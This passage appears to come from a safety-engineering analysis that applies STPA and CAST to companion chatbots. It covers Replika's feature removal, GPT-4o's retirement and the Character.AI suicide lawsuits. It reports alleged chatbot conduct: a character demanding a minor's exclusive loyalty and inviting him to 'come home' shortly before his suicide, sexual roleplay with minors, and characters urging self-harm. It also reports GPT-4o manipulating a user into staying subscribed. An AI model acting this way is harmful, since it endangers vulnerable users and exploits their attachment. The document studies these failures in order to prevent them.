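De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. People judge whether someone is still the same person mostly by character, especially how they treat others, and much less by appearance, so a partner of three years who suddenly recoils seems to have become someone else. In a supplementary experiment, coldness and the loss of erotic roleplay disrupted a companion's perceived identity more than the loss of its facial expressions. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes another survey from the same series, in which Replika users who saw a greater change in their companion's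 identity reported more mourning and worse mental health.

The wording of the refusals may have made this worse. "Let's do something we're both comfortable with" is what a reluctant partner might say, and it presents a company's policy as the companion's feelings. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people describe losing companions. According to a forum summary of that work, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, distress depended less on the technical change than on how users interpreted it. Many distinguished the companion from the company running it, and could believe that the companion still existed but was trapped or censored. A plain notice from Luka would at least have made it clear that the refusals came from the company.

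### Would a way back have helped?

De Freitas and colleagues tested Luka's eventual remedy on 320 users of various companion apps. Participants imagined an update that either changed nothing or left their companion cold and uninterested in them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on average, out of 100.

| Update | No way back | Could return to the original |
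|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning by 12 points after a cold update, but did not come close to eliminating it. When nothing had changed, the same option increased mourning, perhaps because it made users suspect a hidden change.

Participants in the experiment learned about the change and the remedy together, whereas Replika's users waited seven weeks without knowing whether there would be a remedy. The result therefore supports keeping the old version available from the first day, but provides little evidence about restoring it later. Waiting may itself be harmful. According to the forum summary, people who thought their loss was reversible could get stuck trying to recover the old personality through archived chats. Because hoping for a return can keep people from moving on, a company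 that has decided never to restore a feature should probably say so.

A further experiment, with 302 users, tested two changes that a company might call improvements. Expected mourning was 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them.

### Four ways to get the removal wrong

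The table shows how the control action "remove romantic features" fits STPA's four categories of unsafe control action, with Luka's management as the controller. Like the earlier hazard tables, it is an original application of the method.

| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Luka does not remove romantic features when the user is a minor | H-3 |
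| Provided | Luka removes romantic features without notice when an adult depends on the companion | H-4 |
| Too early | Luka removes romantic features from a dependent adult before any support is ready | H-4 |
| Too late | Luka removes romantic features from a minor's account after months of romantic exchanges | H-3 |
| Stopped too soon | Luka ends the removal for an existing account when the user is a minor whose age it has not checked | H-3 |
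| Applied too long | Luka leaves a dependent adult with the altered companion for weeks, with no word on whether the old one will return | H-4 |

The first row describes Replika as the Garante found it, with no means of keeping minors out. The second describes what Luka did next, at least for any adults who were dependent. The same removal can involve both timing errors. A removal in February 2023 came too late for a child who had used the app since the previous summer and too early for an adult who had received no warning.

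Luka restored the features according to when people had signed up. The sign-up date was a reasonable guide to who might be attached, and using it kept newcomers from becoming attached to something the company no longer wanted to offer. But Luka could not tell users' ages from their sign-up dates. It told the Garante that it had added an age gate to its registration pages, but existing users had already registered, and that it was working on ways to spot minors from their conversations. Unless it also checked the older accounts, a 15-year-old who had joined in 2022 could have regained the features that prompted the alarm. The date rule could also exclude people who needed the features back, such as a long-standing user who deleted their account in despair and then opened a new one.

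By February 2023, leaving the features in place exposed minors to them, while removing them from everyone hurt attached adults. Luka could not remove them only from minors because it had no reliable way to tell which users were minors.

Luka did have a rough way to tell adults from minors. Erotic roleplay was a paid feature, and Luka later proposed payment card details to the Garante as an extra age check. It could have suspended the feature only for users it could not match to an adult's card, told them why, and offered them a quick way to prove their age. Some teenagers using a parent's card would have kept access, and some adults would have lost it because they refused to prove their age, but both hazards would have affected fewer people.

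No option in February 2023 was entirely safe, so SC-3 and SC-4 have to apply earlier. A company needs to be able to keep minors out of romantic features before it offers them. Before selling anything that people may come to depend on, it also needs a way to withdraw it at short notice. Both are easier to set up before launch, when no users are attached yet.

Kuyda told Reuters that users were never meant to get so involved with their companions. If management believed this, its process model was badly out of date. Researchers had described emotional dependence on Replika in 2022, and Luka's records showed which subscribers had chosen "partner" or "spouse". Those labels indicate who would feel the removal most, though they do not identify dependent users.

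### The regulator's missing feedback

The Garante was also a controller, and its order could be unsafe in the same way as Luka's removal. The unsafe control action is the regulator ordering an immediate halt to a companion service when some adults in the country depend on it. Adults in Italy who depended on Replika lost more than users elsewhere did, because they lost the whole companion.

The authority applied the order to everyone in Italy partly because Replika had no age check. Without one, neither Luka nor the regulator could tell children from adults, so both of their process models lacked information about which users were children.

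The authority also had little information about the adults. Press tests and app reviews can show what a chatbot sends to a child, but not how many people would struggle without it. The Garante considered emotionally vulnerable users, but only as people whom the chatbot's replies might harm. It asked Luka to report within 20 days on its steps to comply, but not on how users were coping. The conditions it set in June 2023 covered privacy notices, age gates, data rights and the reporting of inappropriate replies. None concerned people who had lost a companion, in Italy or anywhere else.

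The authority still had a strong case for acting at once. It had evidence that a service was sending sexual content to children, and every week of consultation would have left them exposed. Its legal powers also concern personal data, so they are poorly suited to managing the end of a relationship. But it could have ordered Luka to immediately block anyone who did not prove they were an adult, and let verified adults keep access for a few weeks. It could also have required Luka to include a helpline notice on the screen telling Italian users the service was gone.

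### Management of change

In chemical plants and other hazardous industries, management of change is the standard safeguard against this kind of surprise. Before anyone alters equipment, software or procedures, they describe the change and work out which assumptions in the existing hazard analysis it might invalidate. Someone with the authority to stop the change then reviews it, and the team plans how to introduce it, what to monitor and how to reverse it. Such a review should have caught the changes to the catalyst at Moerdijk.

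Software companies also review changes, but mostly to check whether the new version works. Such a review could have approved Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, since the filter did block it. In a safety review, the reviewers would have started from SC-4 and asked which users would experience the change as abrupt.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, offer a short set of questions for such a review. They compared 30 changes or closures at 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026 and rated each on four risks that a company can assess beforehand:

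- whether the change removes something that sustains the relationship
- whether it directly affects an identifiably vulnerable group, such as children
- whether the company fails to explain it adequately in advance
- whether the company offers no practical help with the transition

Replika's removal affected general users, so it did not rate high on the second risk, but it rated high on all the others. Twenty of the 30 changes came without adequate warning, and 22 came with no practical help. Among the companies that did help, Inflection let users of its Pi chatbot export their conversations, and the maker of Moxie, a robot for young children, released a version intended to keep its basic functions working after the company shut down its servers.

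Do and colleagues then analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after each of 19 of these events. They used unrelated forums, such as one about films, to account for wider changes in mood. After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 100 posts in 10,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 111 would do so afterwards. The plausible range for the change in the odds of suicidal thoughts runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise, so there may have been no increase.

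When a change removed something that sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than when it did not, with a plausible range of 10% to 91%. When the company offered no practical help, the odds of posts expressing loneliness rose 49% more than when it did. Both estimates come from only 19 events, most of which had already provoked complaints when the researchers selected them, so the estimates may overstate the effect of an ordinary update.

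The evidence on advance notice is mixed. Do and colleagues found no immediate benefit, but expressions of depression grew faster over the following days when the company had communicated poorly. They also cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially among the more attached. Soulmate, another companion app, gave users about a week's notice before it shut down in 2023, and many still described the loss as a death. Notice probably helps more when users can also keep something, such as their conversation history.

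*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez et al., 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. It tentatively concludes that the distress resembles a breakup or a grief that other people do not recognise. Some users tried to rebuild the companion on another service from saved chats, while others wanted to avoid chatbots altogether.

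### Later withdrawals

OpenAI and Character.AI have since withdrawn companions in different ways, with more notice in some cases than Luka gave.

| Withdrawal | Notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic roleplay, February 2023 | None | Restored for older accounts after seven weeks |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Restored after protests |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | Permanent retirement |
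| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | About a month | A daily limit, then a ban |

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. It presumably saw this as an upgrade, but some users saw the old model as a friend or partner and protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitting that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". His apology did not mention users' relationships with the model. He had also warned against unhealthy reliance on AI for psychological support, and anyone who shares that worry has a reason not to keep the old model running forever.

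The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of 1,482 #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed emotional attachment. Being forced to switch turned people's frustration into demands for choice and fair treatment, but did not seem to deepen their attachment. Some felt unable to move their companion elsewhere, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Everyone in the sample had joined a protest, so the 27% does not apply to GPT-4o's users in general.

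OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, then announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model for good on 13 February. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in China, reported that users' shock at the first removal had turned to despair and mourning. One user made a funeral video and said in it that she had meant to cancel her subscription, but GPT-4o had asked her to think of the new model as their child. That message may have comforted her, but it also kept her as a customer. A review of the change should therefore cover what the companion will tell users about its own retirement.

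The second removal allowed people to say goodbye and left them with less false hope, but nobody appears to have measured whether they coped better. A simple comparison with the first removal, in August, would be misleading because that one turned out to be temporary and the second was final. By the second removal, many of the people most upset in August had also had six months to prepare or leave.

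In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November to protect them. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed the chats. It had already restricted romantic and mature conversations for teenagers, and it was under legal and regulatory pressure after the death of a 14-year-old user. Removing the chats enforces SC-3 much more firmly than a filter does, if the age check works. It also ends the relationship for every teenager who depends on a character, and for any adult misclassified as a minor.

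Phasing in the change was better than Luka's overnight removal, at least by the logic of SC-4. A two-hour daily limit gives a heavy user some practice at doing without the companion, though it could also make those two hours feel more precious. No published study seems to have compared a gradual ending with a sudden one for teenagers.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues, whose study included Character.AI users, found that people compared their grief to losing a human, and they argue that no company has yet deliberately designed how a companion should end. Do and colleagues note that losing access was highly distressing for some of the young users. In their own analysis, they found no detectably worse effects from changes aimed at vulnerable groups than from other changes, but few changes were of that kind, and teenagers who had lost their characters may have stopped posting in the forum.

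The benefits are just as uncertain. Some of the teenagers will have gone back to friends or found they did not miss the app, while others will have rebuilt the same character on a service with weaker protections. Character.AI's own usage figures would look the same in either case.

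## The Character.AI lawsuits analysed as a control failure

Character.AI closed open-ended chat to teenagers 21 months after the death that led to the best-documented lawsuit against it. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that ran the service (Central Florida Public Media, *Orlando mother sues over AI platform's role in boy's death by suicide*, 2024). She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

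### What Garcia alleged

The clearest account of the case is the *Order* (2025) in which Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether the case could go ahead. Judges at that stage assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the account is Garcia's, and no court has tested it.

Sewell downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He talked to several characters, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One engaged him in romantic and sexual role-play. Another, Daenerys Targaryen, asked him to stay faithful to her and not to entertain other women's interest.

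Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the junior varsity basketball team. He later began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a single day without Daenerys, and that they both became depressed when they were apart. As his schoolwork and mental health declined, his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist blamed social media, not knowing that he used Character.AI.

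On 23 February 2024, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and told Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come right now, and it urged him to. He died soon afterwards. (The order gives the year as 2025, which is a misprint.)

The journal entry is better evidence of emotional dependence than anything in the Replika surveys, which measured attachment. In it, Sewell described distress whenever the companion was unavailable, and by Garcia's account he kept using the chatbot while the rest of his life got worse.

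### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. In a motion quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, they said that courts had consistently dismissed such claims against media and technology companies, even when the speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. Garcia replied that her case was about design. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she argued that the defendants had built a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would behave as it did.

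In May 2025, Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how they were alike.

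Conway's answer depended on whether the output expressed anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who reasoned that a company makes an expressive choice when it programs an algorithm to remove posts with a particular viewpoint. Barrett questioned whether the same is true when a company lets a language model decide what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the language model's decisions.

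The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### Product, service and duty

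The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Conway separated the app from the ideas expressed in it. She cited a Florida case about a driver allegedly distracted by the Lyft app, in which the court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design. Garcia could therefore pursue her product claims as far as they concerned defects in the app. She had alleged several: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering.

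A safety analyst has a practical reason to make a similar distinction between individual replies and features of the service. An age check or a reporting button affects every conversation, while correcting one bad reply protects only one user.

On negligence, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway found that by releasing the app they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control, which was enough for a duty under Florida law. She dismissed only one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough in the legal sense and was directed at Sewell, not at his mother.

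Google said that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, but it remained in the case because Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to pursue it both as a component maker and for aiding and abetting. By July 2025, Garcia had amended her complaint again, adding detail about Google's alleged help and the chatbot's technical design, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

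### The other families and the settlement

Families in three other states made similar claims. In December 2024, two families sued in Texas. One family alleged that after its 17-year-old autistic son complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other alleged that its daughter had encountered sexual content on the service from the age of nine.

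The main Colorado case concerns Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell did. Her parents allege that she told a character called Hero about her suicidal thoughts. It told her not to think that way and said the two of them would work through it together, but her parents say it never directed her to anyone else. In New York, a family alleged that their daughter attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to the app.

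In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle with families in all four states. Conway dismissed Garcia's case on 7 January, according to Legal Newsline. The parties did not disclose the terms, and no court found anyone liable.

### Where the remaining cases stand

Kentucky sued the next day. *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the case as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. The state at first redacted many specific allegations, but in October it filed an unredacted version, described in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). The filing quotes chats from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged disordered eating and self-harm. How those chats came about is unclear, so some may not have involved an ordinary user in distress.

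On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets free and clear of all claims.

The company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would buy the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Under-18s' accounts would not transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

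*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators were still open on 3 December. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private suits against the bankrupt company. States can usually continue to enforce consumer protection law, but they cannot collect damages outside the bankruptcy. If the court approves a sale free of claims, families with open cases would generally have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, not from the app's new owner.

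The sale also puts existing safeguards in doubt. Forty attorneys general asked for protections for children and other consumers in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They pointed out that Character.AI had restricted minors voluntarily and that a buyer could lift the restrictions. Smirks and Pangs has said it will maintain the existing safety standards. In control terms, the constraint on minors' chats depends on the company's management, which is about to change.

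### What court papers can supply

A complaint is good evidence for some parts of an accident analysis. It can provide a timeline and saved messages, and describe features of the app that anyone could check, such as its age rating. Families can also provide information the company never had, including a journal and the date a boy left his basketball team.

Lawyers write complaints to establish fault, and they choose the exchanges that do so. Sewell used the app for more than ten months, and Conway's order reproduces only three of his exchanges. Outsiders cannot tell whether the characters also encouraged him to see friends, or how often. The central question of a CAST is why people's decisions made sense to them at the time. Complaints are weakest on this question because the plaintiffs did not witness those decisions and have no reason to present them sympathetically.

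Evidence from the defendants might have filled these gaps. In a lawsuit that reaches trial, each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. At Moerdijk, official investigators gathered similar evidence. After the January settlement, neither a trial nor an official investigation would provide it for the families' cases.

A full CAST would need the moderation records for Sewell's account, the age he gave at sign-up, the signals used to train the model, and any warnings from staff. It would also have to establish whether the company agreed to change anything as part of the settlement, which the parties have not disclosed. Kentucky's case could still make some of this public, but for now the analysis below is provisional, especially about motives.

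### Eight unsafe control actions

The table lists unsafe control actions (UCAs) in the format that Leveson and Thomas recommend. It is an original application of the method, and its evidence is mostly allegations.

| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot does not provide a route to human help when a user states suicidal intent | H-1 | Juliana's parents' account |
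| The chatbot provides an invitation to join it when a user in crisis hints at suicide | H-1 | Sewell's last exchange |
| The chatbot provides a request for exclusive loyalty when the user is withdrawing from other people | H-2 | Daenerys's request to Sewell |
| The chatbot provides romantic or sexual replies when the user is a minor | H-3 | Role-play quoted in the order |
| The moderation system stops an intervention too soon, when the user is still in crisis | H-1 | Press reports about earlier exchanges |
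| Management does not provide a reliable age check when minors can open romantic chats | H-3 | Garcia's and Kentucky's allegations |
| Management provides suicide-prevention features too late, after users in crisis have used the service for months | H-1 | Features added after a lawsuit |
| A parent withdraws the phone abruptly when the child depends on a companion | H-4 | Sewell's case, and a similar allegation in New York |

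The invitation to "come home" belongs in the table even though nobody mentioned death in that exchange, because the context of a UCA is the user's actual state, whether or not the chatbot could have recognised it.

Taking away a phone is an ordinary response to a teenager's falling grades. It becomes unsafe only in a context that Sewell's parents could not see, so the last row does not blame them.

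### Inside the conversation

The chatbot was responsible for keeping the conversation safe, but its designers had built it to play a character. In one exchange, the character, Daenerys, had apparently just asked Sewell not to hurt himself. He promised that he wouldn't, "just for you", and said he would keep living and trying to get back to her. In a romance, his reply would be a declaration of love, but coming from a distressed 14-year-old, it suggests that the companion had become his reason for staying alive, and that he also connected being with her to leaving a "cruel" world.

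A system that retained this exchange would have had some chance of interpreting the last one correctly. Without that context, a character asking an absent lover to come home is ordinary dialogue, and a classifier that scored each message separately could easily have let it through.

Moderation was responsible for detecting danger that the character could not. Press coverage of Garcia's case reported that some of Sewell's earlier exchanges about suicide came to a halt, a detail missing from the court's summary. If a filter stopped them, the service could detect at least some danger, so the fault lay partly in what happened next. A filter that blocks one reply and then lets the same user carry on an hour later removes the message but ends the intervention while the user may still be in danger.

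A better control would stay active until there was evidence that the user was safer. For example, the service could suspend romantic role-play and keep a helpline visible for several days. Stopping a conversation without offering any help also violates SC-1.

Many users come to Character.AI for stories, and stories based on *Game of Thrones* are full of death. The moderators probably reasoned that treating every mention of death as an emergency would ruin the product for most of these users and teach people to ignore the warnings, although nobody outside the company can confirm this.

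The people who wrote the characters had even less information. Nothing in the public record suggests that they received any about how their characters affected the people who talked to them. Users can create a character by entering a name, a description and a definition, though Garcia alleges that its behaviour comes mainly from the company's own programming and training data. A fan who wrote a devoted Daenerys would probably have wanted her to sound as she does in the books.

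### The company's decisions

Management decided how realistic the characters would be and who could talk to them. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the company promised on its help pages that characters were "good at pretending to be real". Garcia alleges that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Garcia (2025) also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the features meant to hook children included a memory that captured their psychiatric profiles. If so, the company may have been storing the kind of information its moderation system needed.

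The service launched on the web in September 2022 and as a mobile app in May 2023. In an April 2023 interview, Shazeer said the founders had wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". He thought a start-up could move faster than a large company, which had more to lose from a chatbot that might say anything. Google had refused to release the founders' previous chatbot, so they knew others considered the risk serious.

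Moving quickly made commercial sense for a small company in a crowded field. Shazeer also described the product as experimental, to be released for people to use however they wanted. A developer who sees users as curious people trying a new toy has little reason to build crisis support. That process model did not include a teenager who used the service every day and believed, as Garcia alleges Sewell did, that the character was real.

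The company also had very slow feedback about its worst outcomes. Juliana's parents sued almost two years after her death, and Garcia sued eight months after Sewell's. Unless someone contacted the company sooner, it may have learned of both deaths from lawyers. Lawsuits are too slow to be the main sensor for a hazard that can kill a second child within three months.

In March 2025, according to Horwitz, a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a character had turned aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged them towards suicide. The company had therefore received at least one warning by then and had a channel for such reports, but it is not known whether anyone with authority over the model read the email.

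### Google and the app stores

Google's place in the control structure changed over time. It began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing in May 2023 and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, Google signed a licensing deal, which Garcia values at $2.7 billion, and rehired the founders. Sewell had died six months earlier, so the deal cannot have contributed to his death. The cloud computing might have contributed, but only in the sense that, as Garcia alleges, the product could not have existed without it.

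Being a supplier did not automatically make Google a controller, but it would have been one if its contracts let it demand, for example, an age check. The public record does not settle whether they did. Google may have regarded Character.AI as just another cloud customer, and cloud companies don't usually inspect how their customers' products treat teenagers. However, Garcia alleges that Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of such chatbots, which would be more than most cloud suppliers know about what they host. Google told Reuters that it had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

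Google is also in the structure as an app store owner. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for ages 12 and over. Age ratings generally rely on the developer's description of the content, which works for a film or an ordinary game. But a chatbot produces new content in every conversation, so a reviewer could try the app for an hour and see nothing unsuitable. Parents who trusted the rating received inaccurate feedback from a source that looked authoritative. User reviews and regular testing with accounts set up as teenagers would have given the stores more accurate information about what the app produced.

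### What each person could see

Sewell's parents noticed that he had withdrawn, sought professional help, and removed what they thought was the problem. Garcia alleges that she would have stopped him using the app if she had known of its dangers. The therapist had the same incomplete information, and social media was a sensible guess at the cause.

The parents could see the changes in his life but not his messages, which were on the company's servers. The company had no record of the basketball team or the therapist. Together these facts would have looked alarming, but the service offered no easy way to combine them. Kentucky alleges that the service had no parental controls. Even a weekly report of only his hours of use would have given the therapist something to ask about.

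Better information might also have changed how the adults took the phone away. If they had known about Daenerys, they could have treated the confiscation as the end of a relationship and watched him more closely in the following days, though that might not have been enough. The allegation from New York that a girl attempted suicide after losing access suggests that the period just after a withdrawal deserves particular attention.

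Regulators were the last to act. Several states began investigating only after Garcia sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General, and Kentucky's case followed in 2026. Before the lawsuit, regulators had general consumer protection powers but had probably received few complaints about companion chatbots. Their process model was also out of date, because a product described as entertainment gave them little reason to look for suicide risk.

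### Did the service cause the deaths?

Many people find the lawsuits too simple. Suicide rarely has a single cause, but a complaint has to trace an injury to particular defendants, so it plays down every other influence. Sewell had a diagnosed mood disorder, and his retreat into the app may have been a symptom of an illness that was already developing, as often happens in the early teens.

The number of deaths is weak evidence of whether Character.AI raises the risk of suicide. Kentucky puts the service's audience at more than 20 million people a month. If they died by suicide at 10 per 100,000 a year, roughly the rate among Americans aged 10 to 24, about 2,000 would die each year even if the service had no effect. A handful of lawsuits therefore cannot show that it raises the risk, and the small number doesn't show that it is safe, because a family can sue only if it finds the chats.

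Sewell's own timeline is more informative but still ambiguous. He began to withdraw within months of first using the app, which fits both Garcia's explanation and an emerging illness. The journal entry is harder to explain by illness alone, because in it he linked his low moods to being apart from the character. The last exchange came moments before his death, but nobody can know what he would have done if the character had answered differently or if he had never found the phone.

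The claim that the service made Sewell suicidal is therefore plausible but unproven. The claim that it failed to offer him a way out during a crisis needs much less evidence, because it depends on what the service did and could be true even if all his difficulties began elsewhere.

That is also the usual reply to the objection about complexity. Several failings contributed to the explosion at Moerdijk, and Shell could have corrected any of them, though none was the sole cause. A contributing cause is worth controlling if doing so would prevent some of the harm at a reasonable cost. The estimate of 2,000 deaths strengthens the case for SC-1, because a service with that many users is certain to talk to people in crisis, whoever or whatever caused the crisis.

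The reply doesn't show that a helpline message would have saved Sewell, who might have ignored it. Adam Raine died despite what OpenAI says were repeated referrals. The case for SC-3 is firmer, because keeping sexual role-play away from a 14-year-old would be right even if it had no effect on suicide.

The controllers in this case had very unequal power to act. Sewell's parents could take away a phone, but only the company could read the messages as they arrived and change how the character replied, for Sewell and for every other child on the service. Because a CAST analysis also covers what a parent, a therapist and an app store might have done differently, some will object that it understates the company's responsibility, and a defence lawyer could use it that way.

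## Whether the hazards could have been identified before launch

The case for using STPA on companion chatbots depends on whether an analyst could have listed what was unsafe about Character.AI before anyone came to harm. An analyst who knows how Sewell Setzer's last conversation ended can do this easily, but it would have been harder without that knowledge.

### A fair test

A fair test uses only information that was public, or known to the company, by a cut-off date set for each product. For Character.AI, that date is September 2022, when the service launched on the web. For Replika, it is the end of January 2023, just before Luka removed erotic roleplay. Replika had been available since 2017, so its test concerns that change rather than the original launch.

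STPA was available before launch, since Leveson and Thomas published their handbook in 2018, but hardly anyone in AI was using it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, which examined STPA for managing the social and ethical risks of machine learning, appeared in October 2022, a month after Character.AI launched. Even in April 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* said it was unclear whether anyone had used such methods on AI in practice. This section therefore asks whether a competent analyst could have found the hazards, which is an easier test to pass than whether a typical start-up would have found them.

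The earlier tables for Replika and Character.AI contain 14 unsafe control actions (UCAs). The table below sorts them by what an analyst would have needed to find them. Like those tables, it is an original application of the method.

| What the analyst needed | Character.AI | Replika |
|---|---|---|
| The design alone (7) | No route to help in a crisis; help that stops too soon; suicide-prevention features that come too late; sexual replies to minors; no reliable age check | Romantic features left on for minors, or removed only after months |
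| Evidence available by the cut-off date (5) | Requests for exclusive loyalty; a parent abruptly taking away the phone | Removal without notice, before support is ready, or for weeks with no word on a return |
| Later events (2) | The invitation to "come home" | Restoring features without checking the ages of existing users |

An analyst needs little more than a description of the product and STPA's four categories to complete the first row. Anyone could open Character.AI and talk about anything, so some users would be in crisis and some would be children. If the control action is "offer a route to human help", the analyst asks what happens when the service does not provide it, provides it too late or stops it too soon. The analyst can identify three of the seven UCAs this way without reading any studies. The other four come from asking how the service would know a user's age.

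For the case in the last row, an analyst could have predicted that a chatbot might stay in character when a user hinted at suicide in the language of the story. Nobody could have predicted the exact words "come home", but a safeguard could have worked without that prediction. Luka could have noticed the problem with older accounts in March 2023, when it was planning to restore the features, but not in January, before that plan existed.

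Another analyst might split or merge some of these UCAs, so the counts are only a rough guide.

### What was public, and when

The five UCAs in the middle row depend on knowing that people can come to rely on a chatbot and suffer when it changes.

| Date | What happened or became public | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Joseph Weizenbaum publishes ELIZA, a simple chatbot | H-2 |
| 2019 | Studies of mental health chatbots raise concerns about over-reliance | H-2 |
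| Late 2020 | Replika users report distress after Luka starts charging for free features | H-4 |
| December 2021 | Researchers warn that people may over-rely on human-like language models | H-1, H-2 |
| January 2022 | A pilot study warns of dependence on Replika | H-2, H-4 |
| September 2022 | Character.AI launches on the web | |
| December 2022 | A larger study describes emotional dependence on Replika | H-1, H-2, H-4 |
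| February 2023 | Luka removes erotic roleplay | H-4 |
| March 2023 | The press reports the death of a Belgian man who had used Chai | H-1 |
| April 2023 | Sewell Setzer downloads Character.AI | |

Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, described a program that imitated a therapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. That suggests people will confide in a very simple machine, but it is weak evidence that they will come to depend on one. The worry that a predictable companion might displace human relationships is more recent, and *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) cites 2011 work by the sociologist Sherry Turkle for it.

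The early research on Replika was mostly encouraging. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop et al., 2022) reviews two studies that collected data in spring 2019 and found social and emotional benefits but no worrying harm to mental health. In one of them, however, users who had become attached feared they would grieve if they lost access. Luka later made the app more immersive and more focused on mental health. The pilot study of January 2022 then warned that dependence might disrupt human relationships and cause distress when access was interrupted, especially for vulnerable people. That warning came eight months before Character.AI's launch and covers most of H-2 and H-4, although the study did not explain how the harm would occur.

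Warnings about language models in general were less specific. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) argued that people may credit a human-like system with empathy and a stable identity, and then trust it too much. Its example is a user who writes, "I think I need therapy. Or a friend!" This closely describes the people who would later use companion chatbots, but the psychological harm the paper named was disappointment, which is far less serious than death.

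Google's refusal to release the previous chatbot by Character.AI's founders was a more direct warning, though probably not about dependence. Shazeer's remark that large companies have more to lose suggests Google was at least partly worried about embarrassment.

The founders had another hint in June 2022, when a Google engineer publicly raised concerns that the company's chatbot, LaMDA, might be sentient. Laestadius and colleagues took this as a sign that even people who know AI well can come to believe a chatbot has needs of its own. A 14-year-old could certainly come to believe this too.

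### The December 2022 study of Replika

Laestadius and colleagues searched Reddit's main Replika forum for terms related to mental health. After discarding irrelevant results, they analysed 582 posts that 500 users wrote between June 2017 and April 2021. Of these, 218 described negative or potentially harmful experiences and 144 described positive ones, with some describing both.

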